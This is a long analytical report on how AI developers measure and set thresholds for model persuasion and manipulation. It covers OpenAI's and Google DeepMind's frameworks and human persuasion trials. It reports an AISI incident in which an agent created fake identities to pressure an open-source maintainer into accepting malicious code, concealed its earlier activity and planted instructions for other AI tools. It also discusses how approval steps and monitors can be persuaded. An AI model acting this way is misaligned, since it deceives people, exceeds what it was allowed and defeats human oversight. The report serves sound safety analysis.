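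Even so, Google DeepMind is better placed than OpenAI to notice when models get better at manipulation. It evaluates manipulation before releasing a new frontier model, so an improvement should show up in its results even if the people interpreting them are thinking about fraudsters. The same results could inform its assessment of misalignment risk, which may take a model's capabilities into account, but the framework does not include an instruction to use them that way.

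### The agent that invented its own supporters

Until recently, the argument rested mostly on thought experiments. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, found a real example by accident.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents try to solve a cybersecurity challenge. An agent is a model that works through many steps without a person directing each one. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

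In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. AISI found no real-world harm from this or any of the other actions, although some had limited effects.

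Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI's explanation is that it kept looking for ways to finish a hard task, and some of the ways it found involved deception. In several runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going outside the intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would act this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity by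 one agent.

The episode supports the premises about needing people and persuading them, because an agent that needed a person's consent resorted to social engineering without being prompted to. It also closely fits OpenAI's description of Long-range Autonomy, which suggests that OpenAI was right to mention social engineering there.

The incident is weaker evidence about a model that turns on its operators. The agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set, though by means AISI would not have allowed. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. AISI also remains the main source on its own mistake. Scientific American reported that AISI declined its interview requests,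 and an independent review by METR was still being arranged when AISI published its account.

AISI discovered the behaviour through general monitoring, not by testing for persuasion. On 28 July, three days after the first of the actions, its security team saw unusual data leaving one of the systems, and it found the social engineering when it investigated. The discovery depended on the agent having done something else that looked suspicious. If the agent had only sent polite and convincing messages, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

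A persuasion score might not have given any warning. The agent failed to persuade the maintainer, so a test that counted only successes would have rated it a weak persuader. AISI was surprised that the agent tried. AISI had not forbidden social engineering because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Catching this behaviour early requires counting attempts as well as successes, as Kowal and colleagues did with their simulated users, and testing in settings where nobody has asked the model to persuade.

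### Can alignment tests and monitoring take the place of a persuasion test?

A defender of OpenAI can reply that persuasion needs no separate test here, because it hardly matters how persuasive a model is if the developer has good evidence that the model will not act against it, or that it will catch the model when it does. OpenAI lists several such claims that it might try to establish. For example, testers could put the model in situations designed to draw out deception or scheming and look for signs of either. They could also show that human and AI oversight reliably detects and stops harmful actions.

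Two of OpenAI's suggested checks on oversight come close to testing persuasion. In one, testers train a deliberately hostile agent, or pose as one, and see whether the monitors catch it. In the other, researchers measure whether people with the right expertise understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. If the hostile agent were allowed to argue to those people that the warning is a false alarm, the result would be a good measure of how well it can persuade trained staff. Developers could run this test without having a persuasion category in their frameworks.

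But OpenAI does not specify that the agent may argue. It also suggests requiring a human to approve an agent's actions, a safeguard that works only as long as the agent cannot persuade the human to approve them. AI monitors have a similar weakness, because a monitor that reads everything an agent writes is also exposed to the agent's arguments. Some of AISI's agents planted instructions intended for other people's AI tools.

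These safeguards also apply less widely than the reply suggests. Among the three Tracked Categories, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment as a guideline only for models with High cybersecurity capability that are used internally at large scale. Its guidelines for High biological capability cover misuse and theft, and those for High self-improvement capability cover only security. The potential response under Long-range Autonomy would extend the requirement to all three categories, if OpenAI applies it.

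A different reply is that persuading strangers is unlike persuading trained staff. An engineer at an AI company knows that the model may be wrong or deceptive, can ask a colleague, and has usually had security training. If so, a model's score on Reddit posts or election opinions is weak evidence of whether it could persuade that engineer. This is a good argument against bringing back the persuasion category as OpenAI ran it, but not against the tests OpenAI sketched in 2023, which were aimed at its own employees.

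Staff may also be easier to mislead in some ways. They use the model all day, and someone who has accepted hundreds of correct pieces of code from it may not read the next one closely. The backdoor test was well suited to this problem because it required only misplaced trust and no argument. OpenAI's published results do not show which effect is stronger.

Ordinary security can reduce the risk in the meantime. For models at High, OpenAI calls for strict limits on access and for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. In the earlier example, each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of giving in, so the chance that at least one does is 63%. If copying the weights required both members of a fixed pair to agree, the chance would fall to 0.01% for any one pair and about 0.5% across all 50 pairs, assuming each person decides independently. But someone who sees that a trusted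 colleague has already approved may be quicker to agree, and a model could mention that approval when trying to persuade them.

For a model that substantially accelerates AI research, Google DeepMind recommends security that may include measures to stop any one person from gaining access alone. It recommends a lower standard for a model at the manipulation level. The example measures for that standard include insider-risk teams but no measures specifically to prevent one person from gaining access alone.

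A developer could answer most of the objection without scoring political persuasion. For each new model, it could add a reviewer with real authority to the hostile-agent tests, let the agent argue its case, and record how often the agent tries to persuade the reviewer and how often the reviewer gives in. Rare failures would be hard to detect. If a model succeeds with 1% of reviewers, testers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A company may not have that many suitable staff, and those who have already taken part will be more suspicious the next time.

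## Measuring how persuasive a model is

OpenAI's 2025 criteria call for a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. For persuasion, that means measuring how far a model can shift people's opinions and showing that a model that shifts them further could do more damage. Researchers have become good at the first task since 2024 but have made much less progress on the second. People who disagree about whether anyone can measure persuasion are often thinking of different tasks.

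### How a persuasion trial works

Researchers test persuasion much as they test a drug, by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with another that went without. A large example comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Their procedure had six steps:

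1. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test.
2. They gave each participant one political issue, asked three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and had the participant explain their view in writing.
3. A computer randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that had instructions to argue for a particular position, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead, and other researchers add a group that talks with a human persuader.
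4. Participants talked with the model for between two and ten turns. On average they took seven turns, over nine minutes.
5. They answered the same three questions again.
6. In the first experiment, the researchers went back to participants a month later to see how much of the change had lasted.

The effect of the model is the difference between the two groups at the fifth step:

effect = average final opinion after persuasion − average final opinion in the control group

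If people who talked with the model end at an average of 61 and the control group ends at an average of 51, the effect is 10 points. The control group is necessary because people often change their answers a little when asked twice. Everybody may have moved a little or a few people a lot, so a 10-point effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Headlines about these trials can seem to conflict because the researchers chose different comparison groups. A trial that compares the model with a neutral conversation measures the model's full effect on people's opinions, while a trial that compares it with a human persuader measures only how much more persuasive the model is than that person, which is a much smaller number.

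### From rough parity to beating debate champions

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, with 150 debates in each version of the experiment. In some versions, the debater received personal information about their opponent. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that its opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. For someone with an even chance of moving towards a human debater, this would raise the chance to about 64 in 100. The sample was small, so the true increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

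This result encouraged the idea that models persuade by tailoring their arguments to the individual, as OpenAI had feared in 2023 when it wrote about "individualized persuasion". The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give that idea little support. The three ways they tried of using personal information added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. This is not strictly a failed replication, because Salvi's team compared GPT-4 with human debaters, while the later team compared models with and without the information. But the later study is the better guide because its sample was over ninety times as large.

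Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so trials about politics cannot easily show whether a model has led someone into a mistake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a quiz. Its 888 quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid a bonus for success. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People working alone got 70% right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did. Claude also improved accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer.

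The researchers did not find a clear overall advantage when they repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3. People followed its suggestions 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders, and this difference could have been due to chance. DeepSeek was still better than people at arguing for wrong answers. The comparison is weak, though, because the human results came from the first experiment and the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the two experiments.

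By mid-2025, the evidence did not show that AI was generally more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuasiveness. On a scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is about half a point. The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, which makes the average hard to interpret. Seven of the paper's twelve comparisons involved a single written message, and five of the twelve involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

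Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. They tried to give the humans every advantage. The top prize was £1,000 for every group except the random laypeople, who could win only a £10 bonus. In the first three experiments, each persuader argued by text for one of ten positions on UK policy. The competitive debaters chose those positions and had about eight hours of paid research time.

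| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | The 87 strongest performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
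| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with a tool for practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the second experiment only. Measured the same way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching probably narrowed the gap somewhat. After allowing for chance, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

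The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, the coached debaters did exactly as well as it did. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. It therefore seems to win mostly by giving people more information in the same time, and its lead might be smaller in speech, where nobody has to type. GPT-4o moved opinion less than human speakers did in OpenAI's 2024 voice study, which fits this explanation, although GPT-4o is an older model.

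In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased average donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### How many people it takes to tell two models apart

A developer that tracks persuasion needs to know whether its new model is more persuasive than the last one. The number of people it needs in each group, *n*, depends on how much opinions vary and on the smallest difference worth finding:

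*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the difference between the two models. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in twenty when the models are equally persuasive. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect a true difference of size δ four times out of five.

If the standard deviation is 30 on a 100-point scale, the developer needs 2 × 7.84 × 900 ÷ 4, or about 3,500, people in each group to detect a gap of 2 points. Detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 14,000 per group, because halving the gap quadruples the required sample.

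Gaps between leading models are often small. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power as the largest of the time would move opinion by only 1.6 points more.

Their experiments recruited an average of about 3,400 people a week from early December 2024 to mid-May 2025. At that rate, a developer would need about two weeks to detect a 2-point gap between two models and eight weeks to detect a 1-point gap. If each person earns £12 an hour for a 20-minute session, the eight-week trial would cost about £110,000 in payments, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. The delay is a bigger problem, because a rival may release a model in the meantime. The contests with debaters and canvassers finished in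 May 2026 with models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and by that October other researchers were already testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

Testing each named model once would not be enough. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in scale but released seven months apart with different post-training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer that skips the test for a routine update could miss a bigger change than the one between two generations of its models.

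Researchers usually need fewer people than the formula suggests because they adjust for the opinions people held beforehand, which removes much of the variation. If opinions before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls by 64%, to about 1,300 people per group for a 2-point gap and 5,100 for a 1-point gap. The coaching experiment had just over 1,000 conversations on each side of the comparison. The debaters improved by 1.0 point after coaching, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5. That range implies that a trial of this size could reliably detect a gap of about 2 points, so it was too small to establish whether coaching helped by 1 point.

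A threshold can also be coarse. If a developer promised to act when its model was 5 points more persuasive than professional canvassers, the formula would require fewer than 600 people per group, even without the adjustment. Small samples are therefore a poor reason for having no threshold, though they are a serious obstacle to tracking gradual improvement.

The developer also has to get the model's best performance, because an ordinary prompt can hide much of its ability. In the 2025 experiments, models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, while models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3. The conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training, had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Training a second model to choose the most persuasive of a small open model's draft replies raised the small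 model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a version of GPT-4o. A persuasion score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, as OpenAI says of its biological tests.

### What the trials leave out

Participants in these trials have signed up for surveys and are paid for their time. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two turns without losing their fee but averaged seven, so they weren't talking only to get paid. But conversations in the trials with debaters and canvassers typically lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily reproduce this outside a paid survey. If one in fifty of the voters a campaign contacts will talk with a chatbot for that long, an effect of 12 points on those who talk becomes about a quarter of a point across everyone contacted.

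This objection applies more strongly to a propagandist, who has to find an audience, than to the maker of a popular chatbot, whose users start the conversations. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one of these products favored one side, its maker would not need to pay to reach people.

The topics are also fairly mild. For the first of the 2025 experiments, the researchers chose issues on which public support was moderate, so that opinions had room to move. It is unclear from the trials whether a person's view on transport policy shifts more easily than their view on whether to have an operation. King reported that Google DeepMind, in its own trials in three countries, found that success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another. Researchers can raise the stakes by asking participants for a decision they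 actually face. In one arm of *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), the conversation was about a participant's own choice, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one.

A bigger problem for a threshold is that opinions may be the wrong thing to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports experiments in which models tried to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions, with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05.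 Instructions to supply facts worked best or nearly best for changing opinions, but in the second experiment they worked worst for winning signatures.

Fifteen combinations are too few to show that the two effects are unrelated, since the result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5. The pattern is plausible, though, because the change in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A political campaign could use either a model that wins over opponents or one that gets supporters to act, but a developer that measured only opinions could rank the two in the wrong order. Signing a petition also takes much less commitment than refusing a vaccine or taking part in violence.

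The effects fade, but estimates of how fast vary widely. OpenAI's voice study found almost no effect after a week. In the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the contests with debaters and canvassers gave their opinions again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

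It is quite surprising that one short conversation still has an effect after ten months, even a small one. A developer that sets a threshold on the immediate effect will count a lot of change that vanishes before an election, but if it waits to measure the lasting effect, the result will arrive long after the release decision. None of these trials shows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, although most people use chatbots repeatedly.

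A persuasion score also does not distinguish informing people from misleading them. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checkers and an AI model with web search assessed 466,769 claims and found 81% broadly accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect. In the later contests with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with similar amounts of persuasion, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had been inaccurate. Two models could therefore both score 12 points, one by giving people accurate information and the other by making many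 false claims. A developer worried about manipulation would need to report the share of false claims beside the score.

Finally, researchers cannot ethically test the most dangerous kinds of persuasion on people, which is partly why Kowal and colleagues used simulated users. King wrote that Google DeepMind was still working out how to test manipulation ethically on topics such as deeply held personal beliefs. Outsiders can reanalyse the scores from the contests with debaters and canvassers, but the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the contests, does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

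### Using models in place of people

A developer can test persuasion without recruiting volunteers by having one model try to persuade another, or by asking a model to grade the arguments. OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay games use the first method. Such tests finish in hours, cost little, and can cover subjects that would be unethical to test on people.

Different persuasion tests rank the same models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* ran nine published methods on the same 15 models and compared the rankings. The average agreement between the eight reliable methods was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Random noise explains very little of this disagreement, since most of the methods gave nearly the same ranking on each half of their own test items. Among the five most advanced models, the agreement was zero. The methods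 could distinguish a small, weak model from a strong one, but a safety framework needs to compare the strong ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play MakeMeSay at all and scored zero, which accurately reflects how the released product behaves but not what the model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused openly, but when told to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs and scored badly as a result. In the paragraphs where it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the typical model. A developer can avoid this problem by testing a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does in its biological weapons evaluations, but outside researchers usually have only the released model.

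Some of these tests may hardly measure persuasion. In one, the model argues for a subjective opinion. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.90 with a general score for knowledge and following instructions, so a developer could learn almost as much from an ordinary test of those abilities.

Researchers also need to check that model judges react as people do. Human verdicts on which of two arguments was better were available for one of the nine methods, and the AI judge agreed with them 77% of the time. That is encouraging, but preferring an argument is different from changing one's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing models' judgements of replies on ChangeMyView with the deltas that original posters awarded to replies that changed their minds. Until such checks show close agreement, simulated listeners are better for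 identifying models that deserve a trial with human participants than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Placing the 2026 results on OpenAI's 2023 scale

OpenAI's old Medium level required a model to be about as persuasive as typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. In the 2026 contests, the AI moved opinion nearly three times as far as randomly chosen people did, so leading models have clearly passed the middle of the Medium range in text conversation.

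It is much harder to say whether they have reached High, which meant comparable to a "country-wide change agent". The debaters and canvassers were better persuaders than ordinary people, but none was a national leader, so a model that beats them falls in the large gap between Medium and High. Whether it could dramatically affect elections, OpenAI's concern at High, depends on how many voters talk to it, whether the other side has one too, and how much of the effect remains on polling day. The trials give some information about how long the effect lasts, but almost none about the other two factors.

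The results bear more directly on the Critical level, where a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. After talking with the AI, 48% of participants who had opposed its position supported it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders. That is a large effect for 14 minutes of text, but more than half were still unconvinced, on questions where changing their minds required no sacrifice.

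The quiz comes closer to what Critical describes, because a person who accepted a wrong answer lost money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to choose the wrong answer on 46% of the questions where it argued for one, though some of them would have made that mistake alone. After people had seen through one of its false arguments, they followed its suggestions about 60% of the time, down from 73%. Catching a human persuader made no such difference. A newer model would probably do better, but both results are fairly good evidence that a single conversation with a model of this period could not persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

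Developers could define a level that trials can measure, such as "more persuasive than professional campaigners in a preregistered text trial", meaning one whose designers publish their plan beforehand. But models have already passed that level. Companies have sold some of these models to the public for months, and no one has traced a disaster to their persuasive skill. A supporter of OpenAI's decision can fairly conclude that the test does not track severe harm, but a critic can answer that ten months is a short time and that nobody would know how to trace such a disaster.

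### Are biological and cyber tests any better?

Critics of the removal can argue that OpenAI's other tests would also fail the standard it applies to persuasion. Testers use questions and laboratory tasks that resemble parts of a biological attack, because they can't have a novice release a pathogen to see whether a model's advice works. Cyber testers use simulated networks, and a model that breaks into one might fail against a real company with alert staff. Weak agreement between tests isn't unique to persuasion either. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* cites a 2026 comparison of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues, who found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly.

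Critics are right that all these tests are proxies. Persuasion trials at least observe real people, but the step from test result to disaster is longer for persuasion than for biological weapons, and researchers know less about it. If a model can take a novice through every stage of making a pathogen, most of what remains before an attack is the attacker's own work, and one success may be enough to kill thousands of people. A model that shifts survey answers by 12 points is much further from helping someone capture a government, because rival campaigns, journalists, courts, and millions of voters who never talked to the model could still prevent it.

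A proxy test can still rule out a danger even when it cannot prove one. If a model cannot help a novice with the basic steps, OpenAI can release it without knowing exactly how dangerous a more helpful model would be. Persuasion tests could once rule out danger in the same way, because there was little need to worry about a country-wide change agent while models were only about as persuasive as an ordinary person. Models are now more persuasive than every group of people that researchers have tested them against in text, so a standard trial no longer provides this reassurance.

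A developer could instead borrow the deep dive from OpenAI's biological testing. The developer would screen each new model with simulated listeners, then run a trial with a few thousand people if the screening suggested a jump in persuasiveness. To test what existing trials leave out, participants would have to talk with the model repeatedly over several months about decisions that matter to them, while a rival persuader argued the other side. If the model's effect disappeared under those conditions, the developer would have a much better reason than it has now for leaving persuasion out of its framework.

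## Writing a threshold: Google DeepMind's manipulation level and other developers' choices

OpenAI's 2023 scale ranked models by the human persuaders they could match. Google DeepMind defined its September 2025 threshold by the harm a manipulative model could cause, without comparing models to people. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the threshold as a way to apply the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people.

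### What each clause asks for

A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while people interact with it, and if this results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind does not quantify these terms, so whoever applies the level has to decide what would count as evidence for each.

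"Systematically" rules out an occasional success. An evaluator would need to find an effect that recurs across groups of people and in repeated trials. The effect probably need not recur across topics, because a model that reliably manipulated people about money could do great damage even if it could not manipulate them about politics.

"Substantially" refers to the size of the effect, which a trial with a control group can measure. But the threshold sets no minimum duration for the change. Most of the AI's effect in the contests with debaters and canvassers had faded ten months later, so an evaluator could reach opposite conclusions depending on when they measured it.

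The phrase "beliefs and behavior" means that a tester has to measure both, since the petition experiments suggested that a change of opinion poorly predicts what people do.

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "identified high stakes contexts", but the framework doesn't list them. The company says in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it concentrated on domains where its experts thought severe harm was most plausible. Its published trials cover public policy, finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the trials, suggest that mental health, companionship and romance may matter too. A model could therefore be dangerous in one of those settings and still pass.

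Google DeepMind's level also requires the harm to come from interactions with the model, which suggests conversation. If a propagandist has a model write ten thousand posts for fake accounts, the people who read them never talk to the model. OpenAI's 2023 category covered articles as well as conversations, so Google DeepMind's level is narrower in this respect.

"Additional" means in comparison with a world without generative AI, where fraudsters and propagandists already exist. "Expected" brings in probability:

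additional expected harm = (chance of the harm with the model − chance without generative AI) × size of the harm

If a manipulative model raises the chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the additional expected harm is 10 deaths. The model qualifies if "severe scale" refers to the disaster itself, but probably doesn't if it refers to the 10 expected deaths. The framework doesn't specify which it means, or how many deaths or dollars of damage count as severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a similar complaint about the company's biological levels.

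A persuasion trial also does the least to show that the last clause is met. If talking with a chatbot in a trial raised the share of people who buy a worthless investment by 5 percentage points, and each buyer would lose $5,000, the average loss would be $250 per conversation. A fraudster would need 800 million conversations to cause $200 billion of losses, the smallest amount that could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The trial would measure only the 5-point increase, so the loss per buyer, the number of conversations and the time banks take to notice would have to come from other sources.

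Google DeepMind has a way to fill that gap for cyberattacks. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, and experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers and how far AI could reduce that cost. It describes no comparable exercise for manipulation, where it relied on earlier research and its own experts' judgement.

### "Exploratory" and "misuse"

Google DeepMind labels the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it warns that the level may change substantially. Even so, if a model reaches the level, someone with the authority to do so must approve a safety case before the company releases the model generally. In version 3.0 of the framework, the company also called its misalignment levels exploratory, but it said that those, unlike the manipulation level, were for illustration and carried no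 criteria for accepting the risk. In version 3.1 it stopped calling its misalignment approach exploratory, so manipulation is now the only level with that label.

A model that reached the level could still be released, though. The safety case can take into account whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since a further release would then add little risk. Several leading models are similarly persuasive, so Google DeepMind could probably make this argument as soon as one of its models reached the level.

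Google DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is damage to a person's ability to reason for themselves, even if nothing bad follows. *Outcome harm* is harm that results from the manipulation, such as lost money, injury or a weakened democracy. The framework deals with outcome harm. Because it classes manipulation as misuse, it considers what a malicious person could achieve with the model. The company therefore relies mainly on evidence of whether the model succeeds when someone tells it to manipulate, and much less on how often it tries.

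### The alert threshold and the security level

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds a little below its critical capability levels. A model that crosses one may reach the critical level before the company's next complete assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

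In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. On a newer set of 13 more realistic challenges, it solved none from start to finish, so the company concluded that it was below the capability level itself. Outsiders can follow that reasoning and disagree with it, but the company has published no equivalent score for manipulation, so they cannot tell how large an effect would reach the alert threshold.

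If a model reached the manipulation level, Google DeepMind would recommend protecting its files to "Security Level 2+". This is the second level of a scale by RAND, a research institute, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The company argues that stricter security would seriously slow innovation and isn't justified, because harm from manipulation develops more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

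Both reasons resemble arguments for OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion as a risk category. Google DeepMind accepted much the same description of the risk, but used that description to decide how much protection a manipulative model needs.

A model much more persuasive than today's might do harm faster than journalists and rival campaigns could respond. Google DeepMind would have a better chance of noticing such a model because it tests every new frontier model. The argument for OpenAI's approach is that a list of risks is easier to take seriously if every risk on it has a threshold that could plausibly stop a launch. Google DeepMind has not said what result would stop a launch, so including manipulation has so far required little of it beyond some testing.

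The argument about slow harm has also made less difference than it might seem. Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for manipulation as for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends stronger protection only for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

### Four versions of the framework

| Version | Manipulation | Other contents |
|---|---|---|
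| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | No level | Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | No level | Safeguards against misuse, and automated monitoring for models capable of deceiving their operators |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Level 1 (exploratory), with Security Level 2 | Levels redefined around severe harm; safety cases extended to large internal uses of models that accelerate AI research |
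| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Same wording, with Security Level 2+ | Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm, covering weapons and misalignment |

The monitoring in the second row comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, whose misuse levels did not include manipulation.

Version 3.0 changed the definitions so that Google DeepMind now estimates the real-world harm a model would add, where it previously looked mainly at ability. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new alert threshold for weapons, although it scored better on some of the biology tests than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model that had reached the old threshold. If the company applies the same reasoning to manipulation, a model could become more persuasive without getting closer to the manipulation level, because the company might still expect society to absorb the damage.

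Version 3.1 has no Tracked Capability Level for manipulation. Adding one would be the obvious way to cover a model that would help fraudsters steal hundreds of millions of dollars, a serious harm that may never count as severe. Google DeepMind says it may add such levels for other risks as its understanding of the threats develops.

### The human trials of March 2026

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the most detailed account of how Google DeepMind tests for manipulation. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

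Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told this second model not to deceive or invent facts. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking with a model. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and received two invitations to act on it, one of which involved real or apparent money.

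In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or the local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to see an adviser and whether to invest a small bonus. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

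Akbulut and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios, which can make a moderate effect sound large. If 40 of 100 people who talked with a model reversed their opinion, and 25 of 100 who read the cards did, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75. The odds ratio is 2, although only 15 more people in every hundred reversed their opinion after talking with the model.

| Subject | Strengthened an opinion | Reversed an opinion | Agreed to act | Committed money |
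|---|---|---|---|---|
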